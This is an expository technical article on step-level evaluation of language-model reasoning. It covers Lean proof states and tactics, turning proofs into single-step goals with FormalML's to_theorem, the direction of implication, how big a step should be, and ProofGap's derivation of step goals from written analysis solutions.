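# Step-level evaluation of model reasoning

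## Proofs, steps and final answers

Step-level evaluation tests how well language models and other automated systems reason by scoring each step of a solution against a known standard. Ordinary testing checks only the final answer or whether a whole proof passes. Most work on step-level evaluation is in mathematics and formal logic, because evaluators in those fields can often tell whether a single step is right.

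Checking the steps can reveal a faulty method even when the final answer is right. For example, a pupil might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 on top and the 6 below. The answer is correct, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the correct value is 1/3. Leaving aside trivial cases such as trailing zeros, the method works for exactly four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A teacher who set those four and marked only the answers would give full marks to a pupil who cannot simplify fractions.

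Language models make the same kind of error. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of grade-school word problems, includes a problem in which one quantity is 7 more than a second. In its trace, the intermediate steps it wrote before its answer, the model adds 7 to a third quantity instead. The second and third quantities both happen to be 0, so every later value is correct, including the answer. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of the field, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) say that answer accuracy is not enough because a correct answer does not imply that the reasoning before it was correct.

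An outcome score depends only on the final answer or, for a proof, on whether the checker accepts the whole. A step score rates a single step or averages the ratings of several. The pupil who crossed out the 6s in 16/64 gets a perfect outcome score but a zero for that step. Step scores require process-level ground truth, an independent standard that determines whether each step is correct. The rules of arithmetic provide one for fractions. Most written reasoning has no standard that firm, so evaluators rely on human graders, who disagree with one another, or on a second language model, which makes its own mistakes. Computer-checked proofs provide the clearest standard available.

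### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs in a formal language and checking every inference in them. Lean is the most relevant here; Isabelle and HOL Light are older systems of the same kind. Stating a theorem in Lean sets a goal, and proving it means changing that goal until nothing remains to prove.

A proof state consists of the facts available at a given point in a proof and the statement still to be proved there. *Basics*, a chapter of an introductory Lean textbook, gives an example in which x and y are natural numbers, x is prime, x is not even, and y is greater than x. The statement to prove is that y is at least 4, which is true because an odd prime is at least 3. Lean's manual uses the term slightly more broadly, for a list of such goals, because a proof can have several open at once.

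A tactic is a command that turns one proof state into another. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Proofs*, a tactic can fail, or it can succeed and leave some number of new goals. If it leaves none, the proof is complete. Tactics can be complex programs and may have bugs, so Lean does not rely on them for correctness. While the tactics run, Lean builds a full formal record of the argument, and a separate component, the kernel, checks that record. At worst, a faulty tactic therefore causes a confusing error message, not a false theorem. *What is the kernel?* explains that Lean's designers isolated a small kernel with its own minimal language to make the system more trustworthy.

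In Lean, writing "sorry" in place of a proof makes the system treat the missing part as done for now. People use it legitimately to sketch an argument and fill in the pieces later, but it is also the obvious way for an incomplete proof to get past a careless grader. The check marks in Lean's editor catch a "sorry" in the theorem itself but not one in an earlier result on which the theorem depends. To find those, the user has to list the axioms behind the theorem, where any "sorry" appears as an extra axiom.

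According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement. If a textbook step concerns all numbers x ≥ 0 and the formal version covers only x > 0, the kernel will still accept a proof of the formal version. Whoever writes the formal step has to make sure by other means that it matches the original.

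### A small theorem in three steps

One theorem will serve as the running example. For any real numbers a and b, 2ab is at most a² + b². An ordinary proof has three steps:

1. Multiplying out shows that a² − 2ab + b² = (a − b)².
2. A square is never negative, so a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0.
3. Adding 2ab to both sides gives 2ab ≤ a² + b².

The proof in *Basics* follows the same route. According to the chapter, the only clever step is finding the intermediate fact, a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0. A standard Lean tactic for linear arithmetic then completes the proof.

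The example also shows that a step can be "correct" without helping to prove the theorem. Suppose a prover sets out to show that 2ab ≤ 0 and that 0 ≤ a² + b². Together these would imply the theorem, so the step is logical and Lean accepts the tactic that makes it. But 2ab ≤ 0 is false when a and b are both 1, so the proof can never be finished that way. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, likewise count a tactic as locally sound if it raises no error, even if it contributes nothing to closing the proof. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, such a step has validity, because it contains no error, but no utility, because it does not help to reach the answer.

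### Three tasks under one name

Researchers use "step-level evaluation" for at least three different tasks: proving a given step, judging the steps a model wrote itself, and finding the wrong step in someone else's solution. A good score on one task is weak evidence of how well a model will do on the others.

Proving a given step is the task that can be graded most reliably. The evaluator takes one step from a reference proof, a known correct proof that the model does not see, and restates it as a separate small theorem, called a step goal. For step 2 above, the model would receive the real numbers a and b, the fact that a² − 2ab + b² = (a − b)², and the instruction to prove a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0. The model writes a proof in Lean, and Lean's kernel accepts or rejects it. *FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracted such goals from existing Lean proofs, and *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and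 colleagues, 2026) derived them from textbook solutions.

The test gives firm results, but only on a narrow question. In the running example, the clever part is thinking of the intermediate fact, which the test supplies. The step goals also come from a correct proof, so the model never has to judge whether a proposed step is true. Xie and colleagues state that their test does not measure whether a model can translate from ordinary language, detect invalid steps, or assemble steps into a complete proof. Failures are also harder to interpret than successes. A model may fail step 2 because it cannot work out why squares are non-negative, or because it gets the name of the relevant library theorem wrong.

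Some tests hide the statement of the step, so the model has to supply part of the cleverness itself. In *Mask-Proof* (2026), the model has to reconstruct a key formula that evaluators removed from a real proof. The difficulty is then in grading the answer. For step 1, (b − a)² is as good an answer as (a − b)², but a program that compares strings would mark it wrong. *Mask-Proof* rejects string matching for grading, and adds that symbolic tools come with no general guarantee and that expert grading does not scale.

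When a model writes its own steps, it may take any route to the answer in ordinary language, so there is no fixed list of steps and someone has to decide where each one begins and ends. Evaluators often split solutions at sentences or blank lines, and Lee and Hockenmaier warn that the resulting steps can vary a good deal in size. The split alone can change a solution's average score. A solution with one fatal error scores 50% if the grader splits it into two steps and 95% if it is split into twenty.

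Checking each step separately also does not show whether the steps together support the conclusion. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) adds a second pass for this, after a theorem prover has labelled the individual steps. The pass goes through the trace in order and keeps each step that is true and does not already follow from the steps kept so far. It then tests whether the kept steps are enough to establish the conclusion, so a trace of true but irrelevant steps fails.

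Lee and Hockenmaier point out that deleting a step from a correct trace leaves the next step valid, since it still follows from what came before, though a reader can no longer see why. An extreme case in mathematics is a "solution" to the running example that consists of the single line 2ab ≤ a² + b², which is true for all real numbers. A checker that tests only whether each line follows would pass it. Even when a trace includes every step, a perfect score does not establish that the model arrived at its answer that way.

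Asking a model to find the wrong step in someone else's solution tests how well it reads reasoning. If step 1 of the running example were changed to a² − 2ab + b² = (a + b)², the equation would be false, but the next line, a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, would still be true, and so would the theorem. As with cancelling the sixes, a wrong step leads to a correct result. The model should name step 1 as the first error, meaning the earliest incorrect step.

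*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a strict version of this task, with 200 proofs that consist of chains of equations. About half are correct and the rest are corrupted, so a model that only had to answer "correct" or "incorrect" could get about half right by guessing. The model must therefore list the rewrites that justify every step of a proof it accepts, or describe the first incorrect step of a proof it rejects. A high score is evidence that the model checks proofs carefully, but not that it could have found them. Corruptions introduced on purpose may also be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes models make by themselves. A language model needs the same checking skill to grade another model's trace.

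### Where the idea came from

Proof assistants supplied the first large collections of steps. The early results describe small networks, and the scores have no bearing on current models. *HolStep* (Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy, 2017) collected about 2.2 million statements from 11,400 proofs in HOL Light. Half had been useful in the final proof, and half had turned up along the way without being needed. The task was to tell them apart, so it tested usefulness, not validity. The best networks were right 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and they did just as well without seeing the theorem being proved. Kaliszyk and colleagues concluded that the networks were matching patterns of characters, not reasoning. In *IsarStep* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020), the model had to write a missing intermediate statement. From the standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, it would see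 2b² = a² and the later claim that a = 2c for some integer c, and it had to supply "a is even". The best model reproduced the human author's statement in 24.3% of cases. Automated provers then looked for other statements that would have worked equally well, which raised the figure to 29.4%. Li and colleagues acknowledged that where the provers could get from the earlier facts to the later claim unaided, this check would accept even a trivial statement such as 1 = 1 as a valid intermediate step.

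The contrast between steps and outcomes in ordinary-language reasoning owes much to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). They trained models on grade-school word problems with feedback on either the final answer alone or the reasoning, and found that the two approaches could match on answers while differing on steps. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer, which a computer can count. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. To measure it, human annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Uesato and colleagues counted trace errors only among right answers because bad reasoning is easy to filter out when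 it leads to a wrong answer but much harder to catch when the answer is right.

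## Splitting a Lean proof into single-step goals

A finished Lean proof passes through a series of proof states, one after each tactic. To turn the proof into test questions, an evaluator picks two states and writes a small theorem about what happens between them. The evaluator must decide how far apart the states should be and how to turn the pair into a theorem. The second decision is harder than it looks because Lean proofs usually run backwards, from the statement to be proved towards known facts.

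### The running example in Lean

The theorem that 2ab ≤ a² + b² takes four lines in Lean, after the line that states it:

```lean
theorem two_ab_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  rw [← sub_nonneg]
  have h : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 - 2 * a * b = (a - b) ^ 2 := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact sq_nonneg (a - b)
```

Line 1 does the last step of the ordinary proof in reverse. The library theorem `sub_nonneg` states that 0 ≤ x − y exactly when y ≤ x, and `rw` ("rewrite") uses it to move everything to one side of the inequality. Line 2 states the identity that the proof depends on, calls it h, and proves it with `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities. Line 3 rewrites the goal with h. Line 4 finishes the proof with `sq_nonneg`, the library theorem that squares are never negative.

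| Point in the proof | Facts available about a and b | Statement still to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2ab ≤ a² + b² |
| After line 1 | none | 0 ≤ a² + b² − 2ab |
| After line 2 | h: a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)² | 0 ≤ a² + b² − 2ab |
| After line 3 | h | 0 ≤ (a − b)² |
| After line 4 | | nothing |

### Why extract_goal is not enough

According to its documentation, the *extract_goal* tactic in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, prints the current goal as a stand-alone theorem and leaves out irrelevant variables.

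If an evaluator runs `extract_goal` after line 1 of the example, it prints the theorem that 0 ≤ a² + b² − 2ab for all real a and b. Proving that theorem takes lines 2, 3 and 4, which are the whole rest of the proof. Running the tactic at the start gives back the original theorem. An evaluator who ran it before every line would get four overlapping problems, and only the last would cover a single line. None of them would isolate what line 1 does, because a step is a change from one state to another and `extract_goal` uses only one state at a time. Yang and colleagues give this as their reason for building a new tool for FormalML.

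### How to_theorem builds a step goal

Their tool is a Lean tactic, `to_theorem`, which handles a line of a proof as follows:

1. It records the proof state immediately before the line and immediately after it.
2. It writes a theorem that keeps the available facts, adds the earlier goal as one more hypothesis, and has the later goal as its conclusion.
3. It takes the line's own tactics as the reference proof, but runs them on the new hypothesis. Once they have turned the earlier goal into the later one, the hypothesis matches the conclusion and the proof is complete.

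A line that closes the goal leaves no later goal to use as a conclusion. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a single `apply` finishes the proof that a certain function is measurable, so the step goal is the statement that was open before that line, with no extra hypothesis.

Applied to the running example, the method gives these step goals:

| Line | Given | To prove | Reference proof |
|---|---|---|---|
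| 1 | 2ab ≤ a² + b² | 0 ≤ a² + b² − 2ab | rewrite the given fact with `sub_nonneg` |
| 2 | nothing | a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)² | `ring` |
| 3 | h, and 0 ≤ a² + b² − 2ab | 0 ≤ (a − b)² | rewrite the given inequality with h |
| 4 | h | 0 ≤ (a − b)² | `sq_nonneg` |

Line 2 adds a fact but leaves the goal unchanged, so comparing the goals before and after it would give the trivial problem of proving 0 ≤ a² + b² − 2ab from itself. The table therefore uses the identity stated in line 2 as the step goal.

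FormalML illustrates the extraction with a nine-line proof that the gradient of b·(Ax) with respect to x is Aᵀb, where A is a matrix and b and x are vectors. Before line 8, the goal is that the absolute value of a long expression is at most a‖x − y‖, where a is a positive number and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two points. Line 8 expands the dot products, everything inside the absolute value cancels, and the goal becomes 0 ≤ a‖x − y‖. The extracted theorem has the long inequality as its hypothesis and the short one as its conclusion.

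Because `to_theorem` runs inside Lean, it works from the proof state itself rather than the text Lean displays, which can leave out information. For example, Lean may display a goal as "there exists x with 2x = 1" without saying what kind of number x is. The goal is true if x is a rational number, but Lean will by default read the same text as a claim about natural numbers, which is false. Miller (2025), in *Code for turning goal state strings into theorem statements*, shared a program that rebuilds theorems from displayed goals, but warned that the approach is "really wrong" and that building the statement within Lean is much better. A statement built within Lean is still printed as text at the end, and this can also lose information. Mathlib's documentation for `extract_goal` includes an equation between polynomials that Lean cannot read back, because the printed version no longer determines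 what the coefficients are.

### Which way the implication runs

A tactic may replace a goal G with a new goal G′ if G′ implies G, since proving G′ then proves G. `to_theorem` writes the converse theorem, which has G as its hypothesis and G′ as its conclusion.

When a line rewrites with an equality, or with an "if and only if" theorem such as `sub_nonneg`, both implications hold, so the direction doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Lines 1 and 3 of the running example are of this kind, as are two longer problems in Yang and colleagues' appendix, where the added hypothesis is named `h_original_goal`. In one of them, the original line replaced aa + bb with 1 because the two are equal.

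Many library theorems work in only one direction. For example, `le_of_lt` states that x < y implies x ≤ y. A prover who needs x ≤ y can apply it and prove x < y instead, which is often convenient. The converse, that x ≤ y implies x < y, is false when x = y.

`to_theorem` would still produce a true theorem from such a line, because the reference proof is complete and its later lines prove x < y from the facts available at that point. Suppose one of those facts is y = x + 1. The extracted theorem then assumes y = x + 1 and x ≤ y, and its goal, x < y, follows from y = x + 1 alone. The original line cannot serve as the reference proof for this theorem, because `le_of_lt` needs x < y as a premise. The proof is in the lines that follow it. An extractor that dropped the fact y = x + 1 would produce a false theorem, and one run on an unfinished proof might do so too.

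Yang and colleagues do not discuss one-way theorems in the paper, its appendices or its statement of limitations. The last line of their nine-line gradient proof applies one, `mul_nonneg`, which states that a product is non-negative if both factors are. The converse fails because 0 ≤ a‖x − y‖ does not imply 0 ≤ a when the distance ‖x − y‖ is zero. This causes no problem in their proof, since the same line also proves that both factors are non-negative and leaves no goal open. The problem would have appeared if they had cut the proof after each tactic instead of after each line.

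Line 4 of the same proof is a more serious problem. The goal at that point is to show that some distance δ > 0 exists such that an error bound holds for every point y within δ of x, and the line sets δ = a. The inference runs only one way, because the existence of some δ that works does not establish that a works. The step goal that `to_theorem` would write is still true, but proving it takes the work of the remaining five lines, and replaying line 4 on the hypothesis would fail. If this goal went into the benchmark as a one-line step, its difficulty label is wrong. Yang and colleagues write that the proof can "in principle" yield up to nine single-line step goals, but do not say whether this one was included. Running every replayed proof through Lean and discarding the failures would catch such cases, but the paper does not describe doing this.

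The direction also affects what a full set of solved step goals proves. Suppose a model solves all four in the running example. It has shown that the original theorem implies 0 ≤ a² + b² − 2ab, that this implies 0 ≤ (a − b)², and that 0 ≤ (a − b)² is true. These results do not prove the original theorem, because none of the implications has it as the conclusion. A reader can see that the steps are reversible, but Lean would need proofs of the reversed steps to accept the theorem.

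Reversing the implication avoids both difficulties. Zhang (2025), apparently the FormalML co-author of the same name, asked how to do this on the Lean community's chat forum, in *try to improve upon the `training-data` command*. The post's example is a line that rewrites (a + b)² as (a + b)(a + b), and Zhang wanted to make the rewritten statement a hypothesis from which to prove the original. Under this approach, a line that uses `le_of_lt` becomes the theorem that x < y implies x ≤ y, and the original tactic proves it. Proofs of the step goals can also be combined into a proof of the whole theorem. The approach requires some extra bookkeeping. If a line leaves several goals open, the step's theorem has to assume all of them, and if it introduces a new variable, the hypothesis has to cover every value of that variable. Yang and colleagues give no reason for preferring the other direction.

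Neither arrangement forces a model to carry out the original step. In a finished proof, every goal follows from the facts available at that point, so a model can always prove the conclusion without the added hypothesis. Near the end of a proof this is often easy. The step goals for lines 3 and 4 of the running example have the same conclusion, 0 ≤ (a − b)², and a model can solve both using the fact that squares are non-negative, without doing the rewrite in line 3. In FormalML's illustration, the short inequality 0 ≤ a‖x − y‖ holds because a is positive and distances are never negative, so a model could solve that step goal without using the dot products in the original line. Lean would accept the proof because it is valid, but an evaluator should not conclude from it that the model can do the original calculation.

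### The 4,937 problems in FormalML

Yang and colleagues drew their problems from two Lean projects on the theory of machine learning. Optlib, which began in September 2023, formalizes optimization algorithms such as gradient descent. FoML dates from March 2025 and mainly concerns how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Yang and colleagues updated some of the proofs and added others, including the Bennett and Bernstein inequalities, which limit the probability that a sum of random quantities is far from its average.

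The benchmark splits only top-level theorems, such as the convergence of gradient descent. The smaller results these theorems depend on stay whole, as a library that solvers can use. The splitting produced 2,907 problems on optimization and 2,030 on probability. Longer proofs yield more problems, so the topics are very unevenly represented. Proofs about ADMM, an optimization method that updates groups of variables in turn, account for 1,016 problems, about a fifth, while Hoeffding's inequality accounts for 52. An average over the whole benchmark therefore gives more weight to topics with long proofs.

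The three difficulty levels correspond to reference proofs of length 1, 3 and 5. They contain 3,924, 782 and 231 problems respectively, so roughly four in five problems cover a single line. Length is a crude measure of difficulty. In the running example, the single word `ring` stands for a good deal of algebra, whereas another one-line step might depend on an obscure library theorem that a model has never seen. Length does carry some information, since the models that Yang and colleagues tested did worse on the longer problems.

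Each record contains the file and line number, the states before and after, the original tactics and the library results that the proof uses, so anyone with the data can look up a suspicious step in its original file. The method also scales easily. To get training data, Yang and colleagues ran the same tactic on five other Lean projects, including Mathlib, and extracted another 92,815 problems.

### Choosing the size of a step

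Cutting after every tactic is the most mechanical option, and it gives the most problems per proof. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in Isabelle to train models that prove software correct. The researchers replay each proof and record the state before every step, so a five-step proof gives five training examples. They keep to single steps because predicting several at once was less reliable with the little data they had. They also argue that proofs in their field make little sense as text, because the content is in the states the prover goes through.

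The amount of reasoning in a single tactic varies, however. He and colleagues print a proof from the verification of an operating system kernel in which one step alternates between two tactics until neither can make further progress. At the other extreme, the `repeat rw [dotProduct]` in line 8 of the gradient proof only unfolds a definition, leaving a half-expanded expression that the author had no interest in and that the next tactic simplifies. A test made of such small steps would largely measure familiarity with Lean's commands.

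Yang and colleagues split proofs at line breaks because of how they say people write Lean: an author works out a step informally, chains tactics on one line until the proof state matches the intended result, and then starts a new line. If so, line breaks mark the steps that a human author recognized. This is plausible, but Yang and colleagues base it on their reading of proofs and do not report how often authors write this way. An author who prefers one tactic per line would produce smaller steps for the same argument. Splitting by line is at least easy, because ready-made tools such as Axiom Math's *extract_proof_states* return the proof state at the end of every line.

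Longer cuts leave more of the reasoning to the model. In the running example, if a cut covers lines 2 to 4, the model must prove that 0 ≤ a² + b² − 2ab without being given (a − b)². It has to find the square, the one clever idea in the proof, by itself. Longer cuts also yield fewer problems and make failures harder to diagnose. The nine-line gradient proof gives up to nine single-line problems but only four non-overlapping two-line problems, and when a model fails on one of those, the evaluator cannot tell which line caused the failure.

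Where a proof has stated claims, they are the most natural places to split it. A person can write the plan of a proof as a series of claims and put "sorry" in place of each claim's proof. FormalML's opening example does this for a theorem that gives an upper bound on the value of a function f after one gradient descent step of size a from the point x. The first of the plan's four claims bounds the new value using the fact that the slope of f cannot change too quickly, the second simplifies that bound, the third uses the limit on the step size, and the fourth tidies up the result. Each "sorry" is a step goal, and a model that fills in all four has completed a proof that Lean will accept.

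With claims like these, the evaluator needs only `extract_goal`, because the overall goal inside a claim is the claim itself. *How to use extract_goal result in original proof* (Gu, 2025) gives a small example. The theorem states that if a, b, c and d are real numbers and abc − d, bcd − a, cda − b and dab − c equal 1, 2, 3 and −6, then a + b + c + d is not 0. The proof assumes that the sum is 0 and claims that abc + bcd + cda + dab must then also be 0. Running `extract_goal` inside that claim produced a separate theorem with all the relevant facts attached, which Gu proved with one call to Lean's tactic for linear arithmetic. (Adding the four equations gives the result, since 1 + 2 + 3 − 6 = 0.) The direction of implication is not a problem here, because the author wanted to prove the claim from the available facts.

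However, most proofs in existing Lean libraries have few or no stated claims. The nine-line gradient proof has none, and Yang and colleagues built `to_theorem` because such proofs are so common. A benchmark that used only stated claims would have to leave out most of the available proofs or pay people to rewrite them.

A proof can also be divided according to its structure. *Rethinking Supervision Granularity* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines steps by placing boundaries along the series of proof states. Putting a boundary after every tactic gives single steps, and having boundaries only at the start and end gives the whole proof. The paper's own rule lies between the two, with a boundary wherever gₜ, the number of open goals after tactic t, differs from gₜ₋₁. The idea is that the count goes up when a proof splits into cases or parts and down when one of them is finished, so a change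 probably means that a stage of the argument has ended.

Xu and colleagues used the rule to prepare training data. Models trained on these segments from three datasets proved 64.84%, 60.90% and 66.31% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of competition mathematics. Each beat models trained on single tactics or on whole proofs from the same data. This suggests that the segments are sensible units to learn from, but Xu and colleagues did not study whether they make good test questions.

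The running example shows a weakness of the rule. One goal is open at the start and after each of the first three lines, so the count changes only when the proof ends, and the rule returns the whole theorem as a single step. In the last line of the gradient proof, the count goes from 1 to 2 when `mul_nonneg` splits the goal, then to 1 and then to 0, so the rule makes three cuts within a line that its author apparently thought of as one step. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of open goals cannot capture every meaningful change in a proof.

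Evaluators who want steps longer than one tactic can join neighbouring entries in a dataset of recorded states, but they also have to check that the entries are continuous, meaning that the state after one entry is the state before the next. Choudhary (2026), in *Predicting the Next State Is Not Enough*, checked this for LeanDojo Benchmark 4, a collection of 259,580 recorded steps from Lean proofs. Within a theorem, only 67.27% of neighbouring entries were continuous.

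Proofs inside proofs often cause the breaks. In line 2 of the running example, `ring` proves the identity h, which is a separate goal within the larger proof. A recorder that logs `ring` separately will show "no goals" after it, but the next entry, for line 3, starts with the main goal still open. Joining the two entries would give a segment that starts with the identity to be proved, has no goals halfway through, and ends with 0 ≤ (a − b)² still open. Choudhary dealt with this by treating every entry as an independent single step. An evaluator who needs longer segments can rerun the proof in Lean and record the states at the chosen boundaries.

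## Deriving step goals from a written solution

A written solution states its steps as a series of claims, whereas a line of a Lean proof is only indirect evidence of what its author counted as a step. An evaluator can turn each claim into a step goal, but the claims are in ordinary mathematical language and must be translated before Lean can check them.

Xie and colleagues built ProofGap this way. They took exercises from B. P. Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis* and solutions from a six-volume Chinese collection by Fei and Zhou. After removing exercises that depend on figures and separating those with independent parts, they had 3,015 exercises, which gave 26,116 step goals, with a median of 7 per exercise.

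| Topic | Exercises | Step goals | Step goals per exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, limits and continuity | 529 | 4,033 | 7.6 |
| Single-variable differentiation | 640 | 5,019 | 7.8 |
| Indefinite and definite integrals | 620 | 4,795 | 7.7 |
| Series | 455 | 4,986 | 11.0 |
| Multivariable differentiation | 260 | 2,380 | 9.2 |
| Parameter integrals | 100 | 1,082 | 10.8 |
| Multiple, line and surface integrals | 411 | 3,821 | 9.3 |

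Xie and colleagues chose analysis partly because its steps often depend on conditions that writers leave out, such as a denominator being nonzero or a series converging.

### From prose to a structured language

Autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language, is hard to do in one step. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (Hui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline behind ProofGap and gives a short example. A textbook author might write "Let xₙ = aⁿ⁺¹ (0 < a < 1)" and then claim that xₙ → 0 as n → +∞. In Lean, the translator has to show that a suitable a exists, define the sequence as a function, and restate the limit using Mathlib's definitions. A model that writes Lean directly has to do all of this while keeping track of the argument.

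The pipeline therefore uses an intermediate language that follows the structure of the prose, with phrases such as "We have", "It suffices to prove" and "Assume … holds", and lets symbols stay ambiguous at this stage. The approach has precedents. *Interaction with Formal Mathematical Documents in Isabelle/PIDE* (2019) describes Naproche-SAD, which turns text in a small, controlled subset of English into logic problems for an automated prover. *A Natural Formalized Proof Language* (2024) presents a proof language designed to match written proofs step for step. The newer pipeline adds a language model that translates unrestricted prose into the intermediate language.

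A parser rejects any translation that breaks the grammar. A screening stage then checks the translation against the original for missing assumptions, a changed goal, lost steps, and intermediate claims that are not in the solution.

Hui and colleagues tested how reliably models can write the intermediate language, using 3,600 problems from Demidovich's book. They counted output as usable if it led to well-formed step goals, so a translation that misrepresented the solution could still pass. Qwen3-235B, a large general model, produced usable output on the first try for 44.4% of the problems, or 70.3% when it could reason first. A much smaller model reached 83.6% after training on 2,000 examples.

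A system built only to produce a finished Lean proof can change the written solution more freely. The one in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) removes explanatory text and rewrites proofs that lack rigour. In some school-level number theory problems, the written proof limits a variable to a range and then reasons about it. For these, the system's prompt includes advice to ignore the argument and check every value in the range. This is a sensible way to get a proof accepted, but it would be useless for ProofGap because the steps would no longer be the ones a person wrote.

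### Making every claim explicit

The next stage, elaboration, fills in what the written solution left unstated. Fixed rules supply most of the missing details. Where the writer's meaning is unclear, a language model selects an interpretation, usually from a short list, and a program checks the form of its answer.

Some of the guesses concern notation. For example, |x| means the absolute value if x is a number and the number of elements if x is a set, and f⁻¹ could be an inverse function, a matrix inverse or a power. The program first searches the rest of the solution for evidence, such as an earlier "for every real number x", and queries the model only if more than one reading remains.

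Elaboration also splits compound claims, so a < b < c becomes the three claims a < b, b < c and a < c. The third is very easy to prove because the first two are already premises. A solution written in long chains therefore adds easy step goals to the benchmark, and an average over all goals weights them the same as harder goals.

Variable scope is harder. Hui and colleagues discuss a problem from the 1999 International Mathematical Olympiad whose solution derives f(x) = (c + 1)/2 − x²/2 and then concludes that f(x) = f(−x), without specifying what x is. The conclusion follows by substituting −x for x, which requires the formula to hold for every real x and not just one particular number, so the premise has to begin "for every real x". Later, the solver finds that c = 1 and substitutes it into the formula, a step that works for each x separately. A reader cannot tell the two kinds of step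 apart from the symbols alone, so a language model marks the scope of each variable. A program then confirms that every variable has a scope and that the model changed nothing else, but it cannot confirm that the model chose the right scope.

Translating a step exactly can leave much more to prove than the written step suggests. In the textbook, ∫2x dx = x² + C takes one line, and a student can check it by differentiating x² + C. Xie and colleagues translate it as an equality between the set of all functions whose derivative is 2x and the set of all functions of the form x² + C. To prove this, a model also has to show that no other function has derivative 2x.

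### Four rules for generating step goals

After elaboration, a program reads the solution from top to bottom and tracks the proof state. In the rules below, Γ is the list of available facts, G is the statement still to be proved, and π is the rest of the solution. The notation Γ ⊢ G means "prove G from Γ".

```text
goals(Γ ⊢ G;  Forward P, then π)        =  {Γ ⊢ P}  ∪  goals(Γ, P ⊢ G;  π)
goals(Γ ⊢ G;  Backward P, then π)       =  {Γ, P ⊢ G}  ∪  goals(Γ ⊢ P;  π)
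goals(Γ ⊢ G;  Subgoal P by π₁, then π₂) =  goals(Γ ⊢ P;  π₁)  ∪  goals(Γ, P ⊢ G;  π₂)
goals(Γ ⊢ G;  QED)                      =  {Γ ⊢ G}
```

- **Forward** handles "We have P". The model must prove P from the current facts, and P then joins the facts for the rest of the solution.
- **Backward** handles "It suffices to prove P". The model must prove G with P as an extra premise, and the rest of the solution has to establish P.
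- **Subgoal** handles "We prove that P", followed by a proof of P. The steps of that inner proof become step goals, and P is available afterwards.
- **QED** ends a proof. The model must prove whatever statement is still open from the facts collected so far.

The written proof of the running example, 2ab ≤ a² + b², has three Forward steps. The first step goal is the identity a² − 2ab + b² = (a − b)². The second is a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, with the identity as a premise. The third is the theorem itself, with both earlier claims as premises. QED adds a fourth goal, which is trivial because the theorem is now among the facts. Such goals seem to be rare in the finished benchmark. Lean's `assumption` tactic, which works only when the goal is already listed as a fact, solves 1.78% of the step goals.

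The Backward rule avoids FormalML's problem with direction. If the solver had written "it suffices to prove 0 ≤ a² + b² − 2ab", the rule would make this inequality a premise and 2ab ≤ a² + b² the conclusion. The proof relies on this implication, but `to_theorem` would produce the reverse. The direction matters most when a solver makes a mistake. If someone writes "to prove x < y, it suffices to prove x ≤ y", the Backward rule produces the goal of deriving x < y from x ≤ y. This is impossible without further facts, so the mistake is exposed. The reverse goal, deriving x ≤ y from x < y, is easy to prove, so the mistake would go unnoticed.

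The rules also guarantee that proofs of all the step goals can be assembled into a proof of the whole exercise. If P follows from Γ, and G follows from Γ and P, then G follows from Γ. A Forward step makes the first of these premises the step goal and leaves the second to the rest of the solution, while a Backward step does the opposite. *A TLA+ Proof System* (2008) describes an earlier system that did the assembly automatically. It split a structured proof into independent obligations, proved a "structure lemma" that the obligations together imply the theorem, and then derived the theorem. ProofGap scores each step goal separately and does not assemble the proofs.

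Written solutions suit Forward steps particularly well. According to the manual of Rocq, another proof assistant, people writing proofs probably most often reason from simple statements up to the theorem, whereas Rocq's tactics, like Lean's, mostly work back from the theorem.

### The derivative of an even function

An example from Xie and colleagues follows one sentence through the whole pipeline. The exercise concerns the derivative of an even function, which is a function where f(−x) = f(x) for every x, such as x² or cos x. After stating that f(x) = f(−x), the solution differentiates both sides to get f′(x) = −f′(−x), where the minus sign comes from the chain rule.

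1. The intermediate language records the claim f′(x) = −f′(−x), with a note that the method was to differentiate both sides.
2. Elaboration replaces f′ with an unambiguous term for the first derivative of f. It also attaches the missing conditions, so the claim becomes "for every x, if f is even, then f′(x) = −f′(−x)".
3. The Forward rule makes this the conclusion of a step goal. The premises are that f is differentiable and, from the previous step, that for every x, if f is even, then f(x) = f(−x).
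4. The export to Lean turns each premise into a hypothesis of a theorem:

```lean
theorem deriv_of_even (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (hdiff : Differentiable ℝ f)
    (hprev : ∀ x : ℝ, Function.Even f → f x = f (-x)) :
    ∀ x : ℝ, Function.Even f → deriv f x = -deriv f (-x) := by
  sorry
```

The model has to replace the `sorry` with a proof. It is not given the note about the method, and Lean accepts any valid proof, whether or not it differentiates both sides.

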